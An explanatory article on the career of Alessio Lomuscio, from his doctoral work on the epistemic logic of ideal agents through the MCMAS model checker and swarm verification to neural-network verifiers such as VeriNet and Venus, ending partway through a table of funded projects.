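# The career of Alessio Lomuscio, from the logic of knowledge to the verification of AI

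## Who is Alessio Lomuscio, and what did his doctorate show?

Alessio Lomuscio is a computer scientist and Professor of Safe Artificial Intelligence at Imperial College London, where he leads the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab. He also founded the company Safe Intelligence and is its chief technology officer. He works on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a model of a system meets a stated property, called a specification, in every case the model covers. Testing, the more common way to gain confidence in software, tries only some of the cases, and their number can quickly become too large to test in full. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 585 years. A proof can cover every input at once, but only for the specified property, and only as far as the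 model matches the real system. The World Economic Forum's short profile, *Alessio Lomuscio*, describes the overall aim of his research as formal techniques for validating intelligent systems before anyone deploys them.

According to *Can autonomous machines be trusted?*, Imperial College London's notice of his inaugural lecture, Alessio Lomuscio took a Laurea (an Italian university degree) in electronic engineering at the Politecnico di Milano in 1995, moved to England, and received a PhD in computer science from the University of Birmingham in 1999. Some accounts also date the Laurea to 1999, but that is almost certainly a mistake, since it would leave no time for the doctorate. On *Alessio R. Lomuscio*, a page listing his team and collaborators, he names Marco Colombetti as his master's supervisor and Mark Ryan, a computer scientist at Birmingham, as his PhD supervisor.

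Lomuscio's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge sharing among ideal agents* (1999), is a work of pure logic. In it, he studied multi-agent systems, in which several programs or robots act in a shared environment, each with its own information and choices. When such agents interact, some of what each privately knows reaches the others, and Lomuscio wanted to find the exact laws of that sharing.

### What it means for a program to know something

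The tool for this is epistemic logic, a formal language for statements about who knows what, including what one agent knows about another's knowledge. The definition of what a program "knows" used here needs no theory of mind. It comes from interpreted systems, a framework that the computer scientists Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi developed.

Each agent has a local state, which is all the information available to it, such as the values of its variables and its record of past messages. A global state consists of one local state for each agent plus a state of the environment. An agent cannot distinguish two global states if its local state is the same in both. The agent knows a fact p in a given global state if p is true in every global state it cannot distinguish from that one.

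For example, a robot's local state might be just the reading of a door sensor. If the door is shut in every global state where the sensor reads "shut", then a robot with that reading knows that the door is shut. If the sensor can stick, there is a global state where it reads "shut" but the door is open, so a robot with that reading does not know that the door is shut, even when it is.

Write K₁p for "agent 1 knows p" and M₁p for "agent 1 considers p possible", which means that p holds in at least one state agent 1 cannot rule out. The logic S5, which computer scientists use more often than any other to model knowledge of this kind, has these properties:

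- Whatever the agent knows is true. (The actual state is always among those the agent cannot rule out.)
- If the agent knows p, and knows that p implies q, then it knows q.
- If the agent knows p, it knows that it knows p.
- If the agent does not know p, it knows that it does not.
- The agent knows every logical truth.

The two introspection properties also follow from the definition. The agent's local state is the same in all the states it cannot tell apart, so what it knows is the same in all of them.

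No person and no program lives up to this list, and philosophers have objected to parts of it for decades, negative introspection above all. Hence the "ideal agents" of the thesis title. Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan (2018), in *Knowledge in Multi-Agent Systems*, defend S5 for computer science and economics on the ground that it captures an information-theoretic notion of knowledge. On that reading, K₁p concerns the information that agent 1's state carries, whether or not agent 1 could ever work it out. (The date belongs to the circulating copy. Lomuscio already mentions joint work with Ron van der Meyden, a computer scientist then in Sydney, in the thesis.)

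With several agents, each gets its own K, and the logic becomes S5ₙ, where n is the number of agents. The axioms of S5ₙ don't explicitly link one agent's knowledge to another's, though some links follow from them. For example, if agent 1 knows p, agent 2 cannot know that p is false, because p would have to be both true and false. These links are too weak for many real arrangements of agents.

### Hypercubes

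The first part of the thesis studies hypercube systems, in which one would expect no links. In these systems, every combination of the agents' local states occurs as a global state, and the environment has only one state. With two agents the states form a grid, with three a box, and with more a hypercube. Lomuscio and Ryan (1998) had introduced these systems a year earlier in *Ideal Agents Sharing (some!) Knowledge*. They suit the starting position of many systems, when no agent has any information about any other agent's state.

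Total ignorance of each other turns out to produce a law of its own, and two agents are enough to show it. Agent 1 can be in local state a or a′, agent 2 in b or b′:

| | Agent 2 in b | Agent 2 in b′ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 in a | (a, b) | (a, b′) |
| Agent 1 in a′ | (a′, b) | (a′, b′) |

Agent 1 knows its row and agent 2 knows its column. So agent 1 knows p when p holds everywhere in its row, and agent 2 knows p when p holds everywhere in its column. The implication M₁K₂p → K₂M₁p means that if agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 knows p, then agent 2 knows that agent 1 considers p possible.

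Suppose the left side holds. Then agent 1's row meets some column in which p holds from top to bottom. Every row crosses that column, so whichever row agent 1 is in, it must consider possible some state where p holds. Agent 2 can be certain of that without knowing the row, so the right side holds too.

The implication fails if (a′, b′) is removed, p holds only at (a, b′), and (a, b) is the actual state. Agent 1, in row a, considers (a, b′) possible. That is the only state left in column b′, and p holds there, so agent 2 would know p in it. The left side is therefore true at (a, b). Agent 2, in column b, considers (a′, b) possible. That is the only state left in row a′, and p is false there, so agent 1 would not consider p possible in it. Agent 2 therefore does not know that agent 1 considers p possible.

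Suppose two agents are dealt hands from one deck, so they cannot both hold the ace of spades. Let a′ mean that agent 1 holds the ace and b′ that agent 2 holds it. Let p be "agent 2 holds the ace", and suppose that neither agent does. Agent 1 thinks agent 2 may have the ace, in which case agent 2 would know it. But agent 2 cannot be sure that agent 1 thinks so, because agent 1 might have the ace, so the implication fails. If each agent's hand comes from a separate deck, all four combinations are possible and the implication holds again.

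For two agents, adding this one implication to S5 gives the whole logic of hypercubes. Laurent Catach had already published the axiom in 1988. Lomuscio's version for any number of agents is an axiom called WD. Roughly, if for each agent somebody considers it possible that this agent is in a certain state of knowledge, then there is a single global state, at most two steps of "considers possible" away, in which all the agents are in those states together. Adding WD to S5ₙ gives the logic S5WDₙ.

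Lomuscio proved that S5WDₙ is sound and complete for hypercube systems. Soundness means that every formula derivable in the logic holds in all hypercubes. Completeness, which is usually harder to prove, means that every formula that holds in all hypercubes is derivable in the logic. He also proved the logic decidable, which means that a mechanical procedure can determine whether any given formula is a theorem.

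The route to completeness is indirect, because the language is too poor to describe a hypercube exactly. Hypercubes have two distinctive features. One is that no two different global states look the same to every agent. Lomuscio and colleagues show that no formula expresses this, and then that it makes no difference: they can unpack any system that has only the other feature into one that has both, without changing which formulas are valid. (With an extra operator for what the agents would know if they pooled their information, a formula can express it. In a hypercube, pooling pins down the exact state, so the group jointly knows everything that is true.)

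The other feature is that, whichever global state one picks for each agent, there is always a single state that each agent cannot distinguish from the one picked for it. No formula expresses this either. If two unconnected hypercubes are placed side by side, every formula valid in both stays valid in the pair, but the pair lacks the feature. Lomuscio and colleagues therefore use a slightly weaker condition, which they call weak directedness. It applies only to states one step away from a common starting point, and the axiom WD expresses it.

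### From starting positions to broadcast

In a joint paper, Lomuscio, van der Meyden and Ryan study agents that start out ignorant of each other's states, act in step, forget nothing, and communicate only by broadcasting to everybody. They prove that S5WDₙ is exactly the logic of knowledge in such systems, both at the start and at every later moment. This matters because a law that held only before the agents exchanged any messages would be of limited use.

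The grid helps explain why. If agent 1 announces to all that it is not in a′, the announcement removes the entire row a′. An announcement by agent 2 about its own state removes a column. Either way, the remaining states form a full grid. Removing only the corner (a′, b′), as in the counterexample, requires a fact that links the two agents' states, and an agent with information only about itself cannot broadcast such a fact.

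These strong assumptions rule out a private message to one agent out of three, as well as agents that run at their own pace or have limited memory. Even an ordinary card game violates the first condition, because everyone's hand comes from the same deck.

### Between no sharing and full sharing

Hypercubes are one pattern of sharing among many, and Lomuscio studied some of the others in the second part of the thesis. The patterns range from plain S5ₙ, where the agents' knowledge need only be mutually consistent, to systems where all agents know exactly the same things. In between are systems with a central librarian that stores whatever the other agents know, and chains of command in which each rank has access to more sources than the one below. In both, K₁p → K₂p holds for certain pairs of agents, meaning that the second agent knows whatever the first knows.

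Lomuscio and Ryan (1999), in *A Spectrum of Modes of Knowledge Sharing between Agents*, carried out the survey for two agents, taking every implication with one or two of the operators K₁, K₂, M₁ and M₂ on each side. Cheng (2016), in Peking University slides that go through the paper and share its title, counts 16 implications with one operator on each side, 64 with one on the left and two on the right, and 256 with two on each side. Many are duplicates, because swapping the agents' names turns one into another, and many others already follow from S5. Excluding duplicates, 4, 18 and 38 respectively add something to S5.

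Some of these have a natural reading. K₁p → M₁K₂p means that if agent 1 knows something, it allows that agent 2 may know it too, which is a kind of prudence. Others are too strong to be of much use. Under M₁p → K₂p, both agents know everything that is true, so a logic of knowledge serves no purpose. The hypercube law M₁K₂p → K₂M₁p belongs to the group with two operators on each side.

Lomuscio sought a completeness proof for each logic in this range and found one for all but two. The standard method builds a single model out of all the maximal consistent sets of formulas and checks that it has the right shape. Lomuscio conjectured that it does not for the two exceptions, and left open whether they are complete. One of them comes from K₁M₂p → M₁K₂p, which means that if agent 1 knows that agent 2 considers p possible, then agent 1 considers it possible that agent 2 knows p. Cheng's slides from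 2016 still list this logic's completeness as an open problem, with the conjecture that it is complete, but they retell a paper from 1999 and so are weak evidence that the problem was open in 2016. No later proof in either direction seems to have appeared, though a result on such a narrow question would be easy to miss.

### Kripke trees and the muddy children

The logic described so far covers what agents know under a fixed pattern of sharing. The third part of the thesis is about updating a particular body of knowledge as new information arrives. Halpern and a co-author had suggested representing the agents' knowledge as a structure of possible states, refining it with each new piece of information, and then checking formulas against the result. The structure is usually a Kripke model, named after the logician Saul Kripke, which consists of a set of states and a record of which ones each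 agent cannot tell apart.

The standard exercise is the muddy-children puzzle. Two children come in from play with muddy foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. A parent announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either knows whether their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time and yes the second.

There are four possible states at the start: both children are muddy, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. The announcement rules out "neither". If only one child were muddy, that child would see a clean face and answer yes at once, so two answers of no rule out the states with one muddy child. That leaves one state, so both children now know they are muddy. Each additional muddy child adds one round to the reasoning. The announcement changed only what the children knew about each other's knowledge, since each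 could already see mud on the other.

Lomuscio argued that Kripke models are inadequate for this kind of refinement and replaced them with what he called Kripke trees. A tree unrolls the model so that each chain of the form "what agent 1 thinks agent 2 thinks" has its own branch. One can then remove a possibility from one agent's view but keep it in another's. He gave an algorithm for refining and checking such trees, established its main properties, and showed that it solves the muddy-children puzzle. He and Ryan also recast some fault-diagnosis problems from engineering in the same form.

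This third part is the closest to his later work, since it has a procedure that decides whether a structure satisfies a formula. But somebody has to supply the structure and the formulas that refine it. The thesis has no method for taking a given program, working out which global states it can reach, and deciding whether a specification holds in all of them. The completeness theorems do not provide one either. They establish which laws hold across a whole class of systems of ideal reasoners, but not whether a particular system belongs to that class or behaves as its programmer intended.

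## How did he move from logic to checking autonomous systems?

After his doctorate, Lomuscio worked as a postdoctoral researcher. Imperial College London's *Team* page lists Nicholas Jennings, Marek Sergot and Michael Wooldridge as his postdoctoral supervisors, and a 1999 paper gives his address as Queen Mary and Westfield College in London. He then became a Lecturer at King's College London and a Senior Lecturer at University College London (UCL), and he joined Imperial in 2006. His published biographies don't date the King's and UCL posts or his professorship. He must have become a professor between July 2010, when Smith and Goodchild (2010), in *Next generation of science leaders at Imperial awarded £8 million*, still called him "Dr", and 2013, when he gave his inaugural lecture as a professor.

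His first papers after his thesis were still about logic. The dblp computer science bibliography lists work with Wooldridge on what an agent can see, perceive and know, and with Sergot on deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. According to Imperial College London, he turned to verification in 2002. His first paper on model checking, written with T. Lasica and Wojciech Penczek, came out that year.

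Lomuscio doesn't seem to have published his reasons for the move, but the technical step is short. The thesis's definition of knowledge refers only to global states. If there are finitely many of these and a computer can work out which ones the system can reach, it can also work out what each agent knows in each of them, without deriving anything from axioms.

### Model checking, step by step

Model checking automatically searches all the reachable states of a system's model to decide whether a specification holds. Lomuscio repeatedly used a small example, the bit-transmission protocol. A sender has to get one bit, 0 or 1, to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages in either direction but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver waits for the bit, then keeps sending acknowledgements.

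The first step is to write the model, which lists each agent's local states, its possible actions, the actions it may take in each state, and how its state changes depending on what all the agents do. In the version in *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015), the sender has four local states (bit 0 or 1, with or without an acknowledgement) and the receiver has three (nothing yet, 0 or 1). That makes 12 combinations, not counting the channel's own state.

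Next comes the specification. Here it is that whenever the bit is 0 and the sender has an acknowledgement, the sender knows that the receiver knows that the bit is 0. (The case of bit 1 is the same with the values swapped.)

The search starts from the initial states, adds every state that one step can lead to, and repeats this until nothing new turns up. Only six of the 12 combinations are reachable. The system can never get into a state where the sender has an acknowledgement but the receiver has nothing, for example. These are the three reachable states with bit 0:

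| Sender | Receiver | Receiver knows the bit is 0 | Sender knows that the receiver knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| No acknowledgement | Nothing yet | No | No |
| No acknowledgement | Has 0 | Yes | No |
| Has acknowledgement | Has 0 | Yes | Yes |

The checker fills in the last two columns by working from the inside of the formula outwards. To find where the receiver knows that the bit is 0, it takes the states where the bit is 1, adds every state that the receiver cannot distinguish from one of those, and removes them all. This leaves the states where the receiver has 0. It then does the same for the sender, starting from the states where the receiver does not know that the bit is 0. The sender's local state is the same in the first two rows, so the checker removes both and leaves only the third. That is also the only state where the bit is 0 and the sender has an acknowledgement, so the specification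 holds.

If a specification fails, the checker can return a counterexample, a run of the system that violates the specification. Lomuscio and colleagues also tested the stronger claim that the bit becomes common knowledge, meaning both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The claim fails because the receiver never finds out whether its acknowledgements arrive. In the third row, the receiver cannot rule out the second. In the second, the sender cannot rule out the first, and in the first, the receiver cannot rule out that the bit is 1.

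Model checking can also show which faults matter. In *MCMAS*, a short paper from 2006, Lomuscio and Raimondi checked the protocol with two kinds of faulty receiver. The original specification still holds if the receiver sometimes doesn't send acknowledgements, but it fails if the receiver may send one before it has the bit, because an acknowledgement then no longer guarantees that the bit has arrived.

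### MCMAS and the explosion of states

Six states fit on a page, but each part added to a model multiplies the number of possible states. Ten on/off variables have about a thousand combinations, and 90 have about 10²⁷. An Imperial licensing flyer on the EU-Japan Centre's website gives a washing machine about 100 possible states and an autonomous system as many as 10⁹⁰, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe. The flyer is advertising and its figures are only illustrative, but no computer could list 10⁹⁰ states one by one.

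MCMAS, short for Model Checker for Multi-Agent Systems, avoids listing a system's states one by one. Lomuscio built it with Franco Raimondi and Hongyang Qu, and the first version came out as open-source software in 2003. It uses symbolic model checking, which other researchers had developed for specifications about time alone. Lomuscio and his co-authors extended the technique to specifications about what agents know and what groups of agents can bring about.

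If each state is a row of on/off values, a set of states can be described by a condition on those values, and MCMAS stores the condition. With 90 variables, for example, the set of all states whose first value is off has about 6 × 10²⁶ members, but a single test describes it. MCMAS stores such conditions as ordered binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that test the variables in a fixed order and share any parts that would otherwise repeat. In one three-variable example, the full tree of tests has 15 nodes and the diagram has five.

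Every step of the search then works on whole diagrams. To find all the states that an agent cannot distinguish from those in a given set, MCMAS takes the set's diagram, removes every variable outside the agent's local state, and intersects the result with the reachable states. It does this without listing the pairs of states that the agent cannot distinguish.

How well this works depends on how regular the system is and on the order of the variables. Lomuscio and colleagues returned to the muddy-children puzzle, which Lomuscio had solved in his thesis with hand-built trees, and checked that a muddy child who claims to know does know. With 120 children, the check took between 13 and 17 minutes, depending on the ordering strategy. In another puzzle, about horse races, the default ordering took about 38 minutes with 35 horses but under six minutes with 40. The first of the four strategies showed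 an even sharper drop, which the researchers attributed to the larger model's more regular structure.

Their main benchmark is the dining cryptographers protocol. Some cryptographers learn that somebody has paid for their dinner, and want to find out whether it was one of them or their employer, without exposing a colleague. Each tosses a coin that one neighbour can also see, then announces whether the two coins in view are the same or different. A cryptographer who paid says the opposite of the truth. If everyone tells the truth, the number of "different" announcements is even, because each coin counts towards two announcements. An odd number therefore means that one of them paid. The specification is that the others then know that one of them paid, but not which one.

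In 2006, MCMAS took eight hours to check this for eight cryptographers, a model of about 10³⁶ states. The 2015 paper has a newer version, a faster computer and a different encoding, and compares MCMAS with two other checkers that handle knowledge, MCK and MCTK. These are the times in seconds, with a limit of 24 hours:

| Cryptographers | MCMAS | MCK | MCTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
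| 20 | 0.7 | 47,937 | 35 |
| 50 | 13 | Timed out | 72 |
| 60 | 14 | Timed out | Timed out |

The developers of MCMAS ran this comparison themselves, on a single protocol with a very regular structure. They made more modest claims about how it compared with NuSMV, a widely used checker for specifications about time. They found that MCMAS performed broadly in line with NuSMV on two examples, and expected NuSMV to be faster on others.

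### Protocols, contracts and a submarine

Many security requirements are about knowledge. Secrecy means that an outsider never learns something, and authentication means that one party knows who the other is. Lomuscio and two co-authors built a compiler that turns descriptions of security protocols into MCMAS models and the protocols' goals into formulas. They used it with MCMAS to confirm known bugs in some protocols for establishing keys and to verify that others were correct.

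Another compiler translated WS-BPEL, an industry language for combining web services from several providers. Lomuscio and colleagues tested it on a software procurement contract with about a million reachable states. They showed, for example, that a client who keeps to the contract knows that either the system will be installed correctly or somebody will pay a penalty. Checks like this took a few seconds.

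The application closest to an autonomous machine was Autosub6000, an unmanned submarine for deep-sea research. It had travelled 30 km under an Antarctic ice shelf, where it had no contact with its ship and could not be rescued if something broke. In *Verifying fault tolerance and self-diagnosability of an autonomous underwater vehicle* (2011), Ezekiel, Lomuscio and colleagues compiled an engineering model of the vehicle into 27 agents, including the mission controller, the battery monitor, the obstacle-avoidance system and a human on the support ship.

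They then injected 13 faults that the engineers thought could occur on a real mission. For each fault, a compiler adds an agent that triggers it constantly, at random or around a chosen event. The vehicle behaves normally whenever that agent is inactive. They could then check whether the vehicle withstood the fault and recovered from it. The knowledge operator also let them check whether the vehicle could diagnose the fault, that is, know that something had broken when no sensor detected the fault directly. MCMAS checked 85 specifications in just under two hours on a model with about 47 billion reachable states.

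### The fellowship and the VAS group

In July 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, awarded Lomuscio a Leadership Fellowship. He was one of nine Imperial researchers who shared more than £8 million, though Smith and Goodchild don't say how much each received. They describe the aim as diagnostic checks on systems such as driverless cars and medical robots, to ensure that these meet safety, legal, ethical, social and regulatory standards before anyone uses them. This aim is much broader than that of the submarine study. A model checker can help with a legal or ethical standard only after somebody has turned it into a precise formula, and for many such standards, writing the formula is probably harder than checking a system against it.

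His research group at Imperial was called Verification of Autonomous Systems (VAS). Its founding date doesn't seem to be on record, but a 2013 paper gives its web address. King's College London's *Professor Alessio Lomuscio* gives the group's purpose, in his own words, as the formal verification of autonomous and multi-agent systems so that people can deploy them in "applications of societal importance". The group, now the Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab, still distributes MCMAS.

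### One proof for any number of robots

On his website, Lomuscio describes his research from 2010 to 2017 as "scaling verification", and swarms were a large part of it. A swarm is a collection of robots that all follow the same rules, and its designer often doesn't know how many there will be. Checking swarms of two, three and four robots proves nothing about a swarm of five. The general problem of checking swarms of any size is undecidable, meaning no procedure can settle it for every swarm and specification.

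Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, found a class of systems for which it becomes easy. If a specification refers to k different robots, it holds in every swarm of k or more exactly when it holds in the swarm of k. Most specifications in this field refer to one or two agents, so a check on one or two robots is usually enough. The result needs these assumptions:

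- All the robots are copies of one template with finitely many states.
- At each step, either one robot acts alone or all of them perform the same action together. They have no other way to affect each other.
- A robot can always do nothing.
- The specification is about all possible futures and never mentions "the next step", which would make it possible to count the robots.

The proof compares a large swarm with a small one. Deleting the extra robots from any run of the large swarm leaves a possible run of the small one, because the extra robots could never make the others do anything new. Conversely, adding robots that each copy robot 1 straight after it moves turns a run of the small swarm into a run of the large one. The added robots are then ready for a joint action whenever robot 1 is. The copying adds steps, but these don't affect a specification without "next".

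In their example, each robot moves along its own track, in step with the others, and has a position sensor that may be off by one. It should stop in the goal region, positions 2 to 4, and it halts as soon as the sensor reads 3 or more. The specification is that a robot that has halted knows that every other robot is in the goal region. This specification refers to two robots, and checking it on two took under 0.1 seconds. Checking swarms directly took 18 seconds for 30 robots and over 14 minutes for 60. For 90, MCMAS had not finished building the model after an hour.

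However, these robots hardly interact, and Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledged that their agents could not respond differently to different actions by the environment. Their 2015 paper *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* relaxed some of the restrictions and applied the new method to the alpha algorithm, an existing set of rules for robot swarms. In the same year, their *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* gave a sound and complete procedure for deciding whether a swarm has a given emergent property, and applied it to another existing algorithm, one that makes robots gather.

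### Does the proof hold for the real machine?

In his 2013 inaugural lecture, Lomuscio asked whether people should trust self-driving cars, robot babysitters and intelligent buildings to do no harm. He set out to suggest an answer based on ten years of progress in model checking. One objection is that model checking only proves things about models. If the model of a car leaves out the way its brakes fail, a proof that the model always stops in time doesn't protect anyone from that failure.

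The submarine study gives the most detailed account of how a model was validated. Ezekiel and colleagues based their model on the vehicle's existing design, consulted the engineers who had built it, and ran extensive simulations before they checked anything. Verification then exposed bugs caused by their own oversights in analysing the design. They corrected these and took the exercise as further assurance that the model was valid.

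This is only partly reassuring, because the more dangerous modelling mistakes are also harder to catch. When a mistake makes a specification fail, the checker produces a counterexample and somebody investigates, but there may be no counterexample when a mistake makes the model behave better than the real vehicle.

Comparing a model with the physical machine can catch some of the model's errors. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, who work independently of Lomuscio, study swarms with formal models, two levels of simulation and real robots, and use each to corroborate the others. If the real robots do something that the formal model rules out, the model is wrong. But trials with real robots cover only some of the possible behaviours, so they can miss such a case.

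## What has he done with the Royal Academy of Engineering chair?

In April 2018 the Royal Academy of Engineering gave Lomuscio one of ten Chairs in Emerging Technologies, worth £1.3 million over ten years. According to the Academy's *Academy funds global research visionaries to advance emerging technologies*, his project was "Trusted learning-based autonomous and robotic systems". The Academy had awarded only two such chairs before, in 2009 and 2012.

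According to a post by his Safe Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL), *Alessio Lomuscio awarded RAEng fellowship*, the term is five years and can be renewed for five more, so a renewal would have been due in about 2023. Nobody seems to have announced one. The Academy's page about him, *Chair in Emerging Technologies 2018*, describes his work in the present tense, and his lab still lists the Academy as a partner. He probably still holds the chair, but the evidence is weak, since the lab's partner list also includes a programme that ended in 2022.

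The title of the lab's post is misleading, because holding this chair doesn't make someone a Fellow of the Academy. The chair is long-term research funding that comes with a title, while Fellows are the Academy's elected members and put FREng after their names. A panel of Fellows chose the ten chair-holders. The announcement listed only two of the ten with those letters, and Lomuscio was not one of them.

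He is a Fellow of a different body, the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI). EurAI's *How to apply to the Fellows program* limits fellowships to 3% of the members of its member societies. The year of his election is unclear. In 2020 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) named him one of 64 new Distinguished Members and recognised him for scientific contributions. Distinguished Members need at least 15 years' professional experience and can make up at most 10% of ACM members.

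In Imperial College London's *Imperial academic receives Chair in Emerging Technologies*, Lomuscio said he would begin his work under the chair with simple feed-forward networks, in which data pass through the layers in one direction, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image. He would then turn to large networks and recurrent ones, which have a memory because they feed part of what they compute back in at the next step. He called giving such guarantees "the question of the decade and next" for AI and for computer science as a whole.

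Imperial College London also argued that regulators need a policy for certifying AI systems, because safe deployment and public acceptance both depend on verification. Without such a policy, it said, problems with safety and acceptance would hold the technology back. Nick Jennings, Lomuscio's former postdoctoral supervisor and by then a vice-provost at Imperial, expected the research to form the basis for government certification.

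### Why learned systems needed new methods

A model checker such as MCMAS needs an explicit description of an agent's states and the rules for moving between them, but nobody writes such rules for a neural network. Its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Someone could read them all and still not know how the network will respond to a new image.

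The number of possible inputs is also a problem. Each photograph in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, consists of 3,072 brightness values. If each value can change by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a single photograph has up to 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, variants. MCMAS can handle huge numbers of states when a system is regular, but a network mixes thousands of values at every layer, which leaves little regularity to exploit.

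The specification is also hard to write. Nobody can write a formula for "this picture shows a stop sign", which is why people use a neural network. Researchers therefore often start from an image whose correct label they know, and require the network to give that label to every image sufficiently close to it. Networks often lack this property, called local robustness, and can misclassify an image after a change too small for a person to notice.

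*Dynamic Back-Substitution in Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Kouvaros, Brückner and colleagues, 2025) defines the general verification problem as determining whether a network maps every input in a given set to an output in an allowed set. For local robustness, the inputs are all the images in which no value differs from the original image by more than a chosen amount ε, and the allowed outputs are those that score the correct class highest.

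### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with one input x, between 0 and 1. Two units each compute ReLU(x), which is x when x is positive and zero otherwise, and the network outputs the difference between them. The units always agree, so the output is always 0. Suppose the specification is that the output stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Here are three ways to calculate bounds on the output:

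| Method | Calculation | Bounds on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intervals | Each unit is between 0 and 1, so the difference is between 0 − 1 and 1 − 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Plain intervals, input split in half | The units are both between 0 and 0.5, or both between 0.5 and 1 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Symbolic bounds | Each unit equals x, so the difference is x − x | Exactly 0 |

The plain intervals are correct but too wide to prove the specification. They allow for one unit being 0 while the other is 1, which can't happen because both have the same input. Splitting the input range into 16 equal pieces narrows the bounds enough to prove it, but splitting each of ten inputs this way would produce about a trillion pieces. Symbolic bounds make splitting unnecessary here because they keep a formula in x until the end.

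They are not always exact. If x can be anything from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) bends at zero, so no straight line describes it. The method bounds it between two lines instead. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower one can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. With a slope of ½, the lines are always ½ apart, so the output is between −0.5 and 0.5. With a slope of 0 or 1, the bounds are no better than those from plain intervals.

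A verifier can get an exact answer by treating the two sides of the bend separately. When x is negative both units output 0, and when x is positive both output x, so the difference is 0 either way. A unit whose input can fall on either side of the bend is called unstable, and each unstable unit can double the number of cases. ACAS Xu, a widely used set of test networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, has 300 units per network. If all were unstable, there would be 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Far fewer arise in practice, because many units are stable and many combinations are contradictory.

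### VeriNet and Venus

Lomuscio's group published two open-source verifiers built on these ideas in 2020. VeriNet, which he wrote with Patrick Henriksen, relies on symbolic bounds. When the bounds are too wide to show whether a network meets its specification, VeriNet searches for an input that violates it. If it finds none, it splits the problem and tries again on each part, choosing where to split as it goes. For the example with x between −1 and 1, one split at zero is enough.

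Venus, by Elena Botoeva, Panagiotis Kouvaros, Lomuscio and two others, uses mixed-integer programming, in which a solver handles linear inequalities where some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable unit gets a variable d, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For an input x between −1 and 1 and a unit with output y, these inequalities describe ReLU exactly:

- y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x
- y ≤ d and y ≤ x + 1 − d

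Setting d to 1 forces y to equal x, and setting it to 0 forces y to be 0. The solver then searches for an input that violates the specification. If it proves that none exists, the specification holds.

Venus also analyses dependencies between units. The two units in the example have four on/off combinations, but they switch at the same point, so Venus can discard the two combinations in which only one is on. In a large network, a single such dependency can remove much of the search.

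The original results of both tools are now out of date. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 13 entrants in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, and neither tool is among them. Botoeva, now at the University of Kent, co-entered a new verifier that came seventh. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines symbolic bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used the AI coding agent Claude Code to write the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months.

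### Blurred images and faster bounds

Some of Lomuscio's more recent work aims to make the specifications more realistic. In the usual definition of robustness, each pixel can change independently, but a shaking camera changes neighbouring pixels together. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio (2025) verify networks against blurring, sharpening and camera shake.

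Each of these effects replaces a pixel with a weighted sum of the pixels around it. A blur might give a weight of 1/9 to every pixel in a three-by-three square. Brückner and Lomuscio let the strength of the effect vary and make the weights change linearly with it. They add a layer before the network to turn a given strength into the altered image. The verifier then covers a range of strengths instead of thousands of separate pixels, and with so few inputs, splitting takes little computation. Brückner and Lomuscio proved robustness on several standard benchmarks where the existing method could not prove any, and believe their method is the first for camera shake.

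Kouvaros and colleagues worked on computing symbolic bounds faster. These bounds can be computed quickly by carrying formulas forward through the layers, or more slowly by starting at a later layer and substituting backwards until only the inputs remain. Going backwards gives tighter bounds because it keeps more of the links between layers. Their method stops the backward substitution early for any unit that an intermediate calculation shows to be stable, because such a unit has no bend to approximate and tighter bounds on it would not help.

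They tested this on vision models with between 92,000 and 21.8 million parameters. It gave gains of up to 40% on large models and little or nothing on small ones. The bounds are no tighter, but a verifier can use the time saved to examine more cases.

Another 2025 paper, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, by Vasileios Manginas, Lomuscio and five others, is about systems that combine a neural network with logical rules. The network recognises things in raw data, and the system applies the rules to calculate how likely a conclusion is. Suppose a car should brake for a red light or a pedestrian. Across all permitted changes to the image, its network puts the probability of a red light at 0.90 to 0.95 and of a pedestrian at 0.2 to 0.3. If the two are independent, the probability that the car should brake is between 0.92 and 0.965. This calculation becomes much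 harder with many rules and symbols.

### How the work compares with the plan

Lomuscio began with neural networks, as he had said he would. He and Lalit Maganti had already published a method for verifying feed-forward ReLU networks in 2017. In November 2018, *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, by Kouvaros and Lomuscio, extended mixed-integer programming to convolutional networks and to image changes such as shifts in brightness, though it reported experiments on only one network, which read handwritten digits.

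Lomuscio reached recurrent networks sooner than planned. The dblp bibliography lists his first paper on verifying them in 2019, less than a year after the award, and a 2025 paper on agents with memory. His work on large networks has reached 21.8 million parameters, a big advance on 2018, but today's large language models have billions.

He also did much that was not in the plan, including work on training networks to be robust, on explaining their decisions and on aircraft systems. Swarm research continued until 2020, partly with Academy money. SAIL's *Projects* also lists three outside projects since 2018, all now finished:

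| Project | Funder | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | DARPA, the US defence research agency | 2018–2022 |
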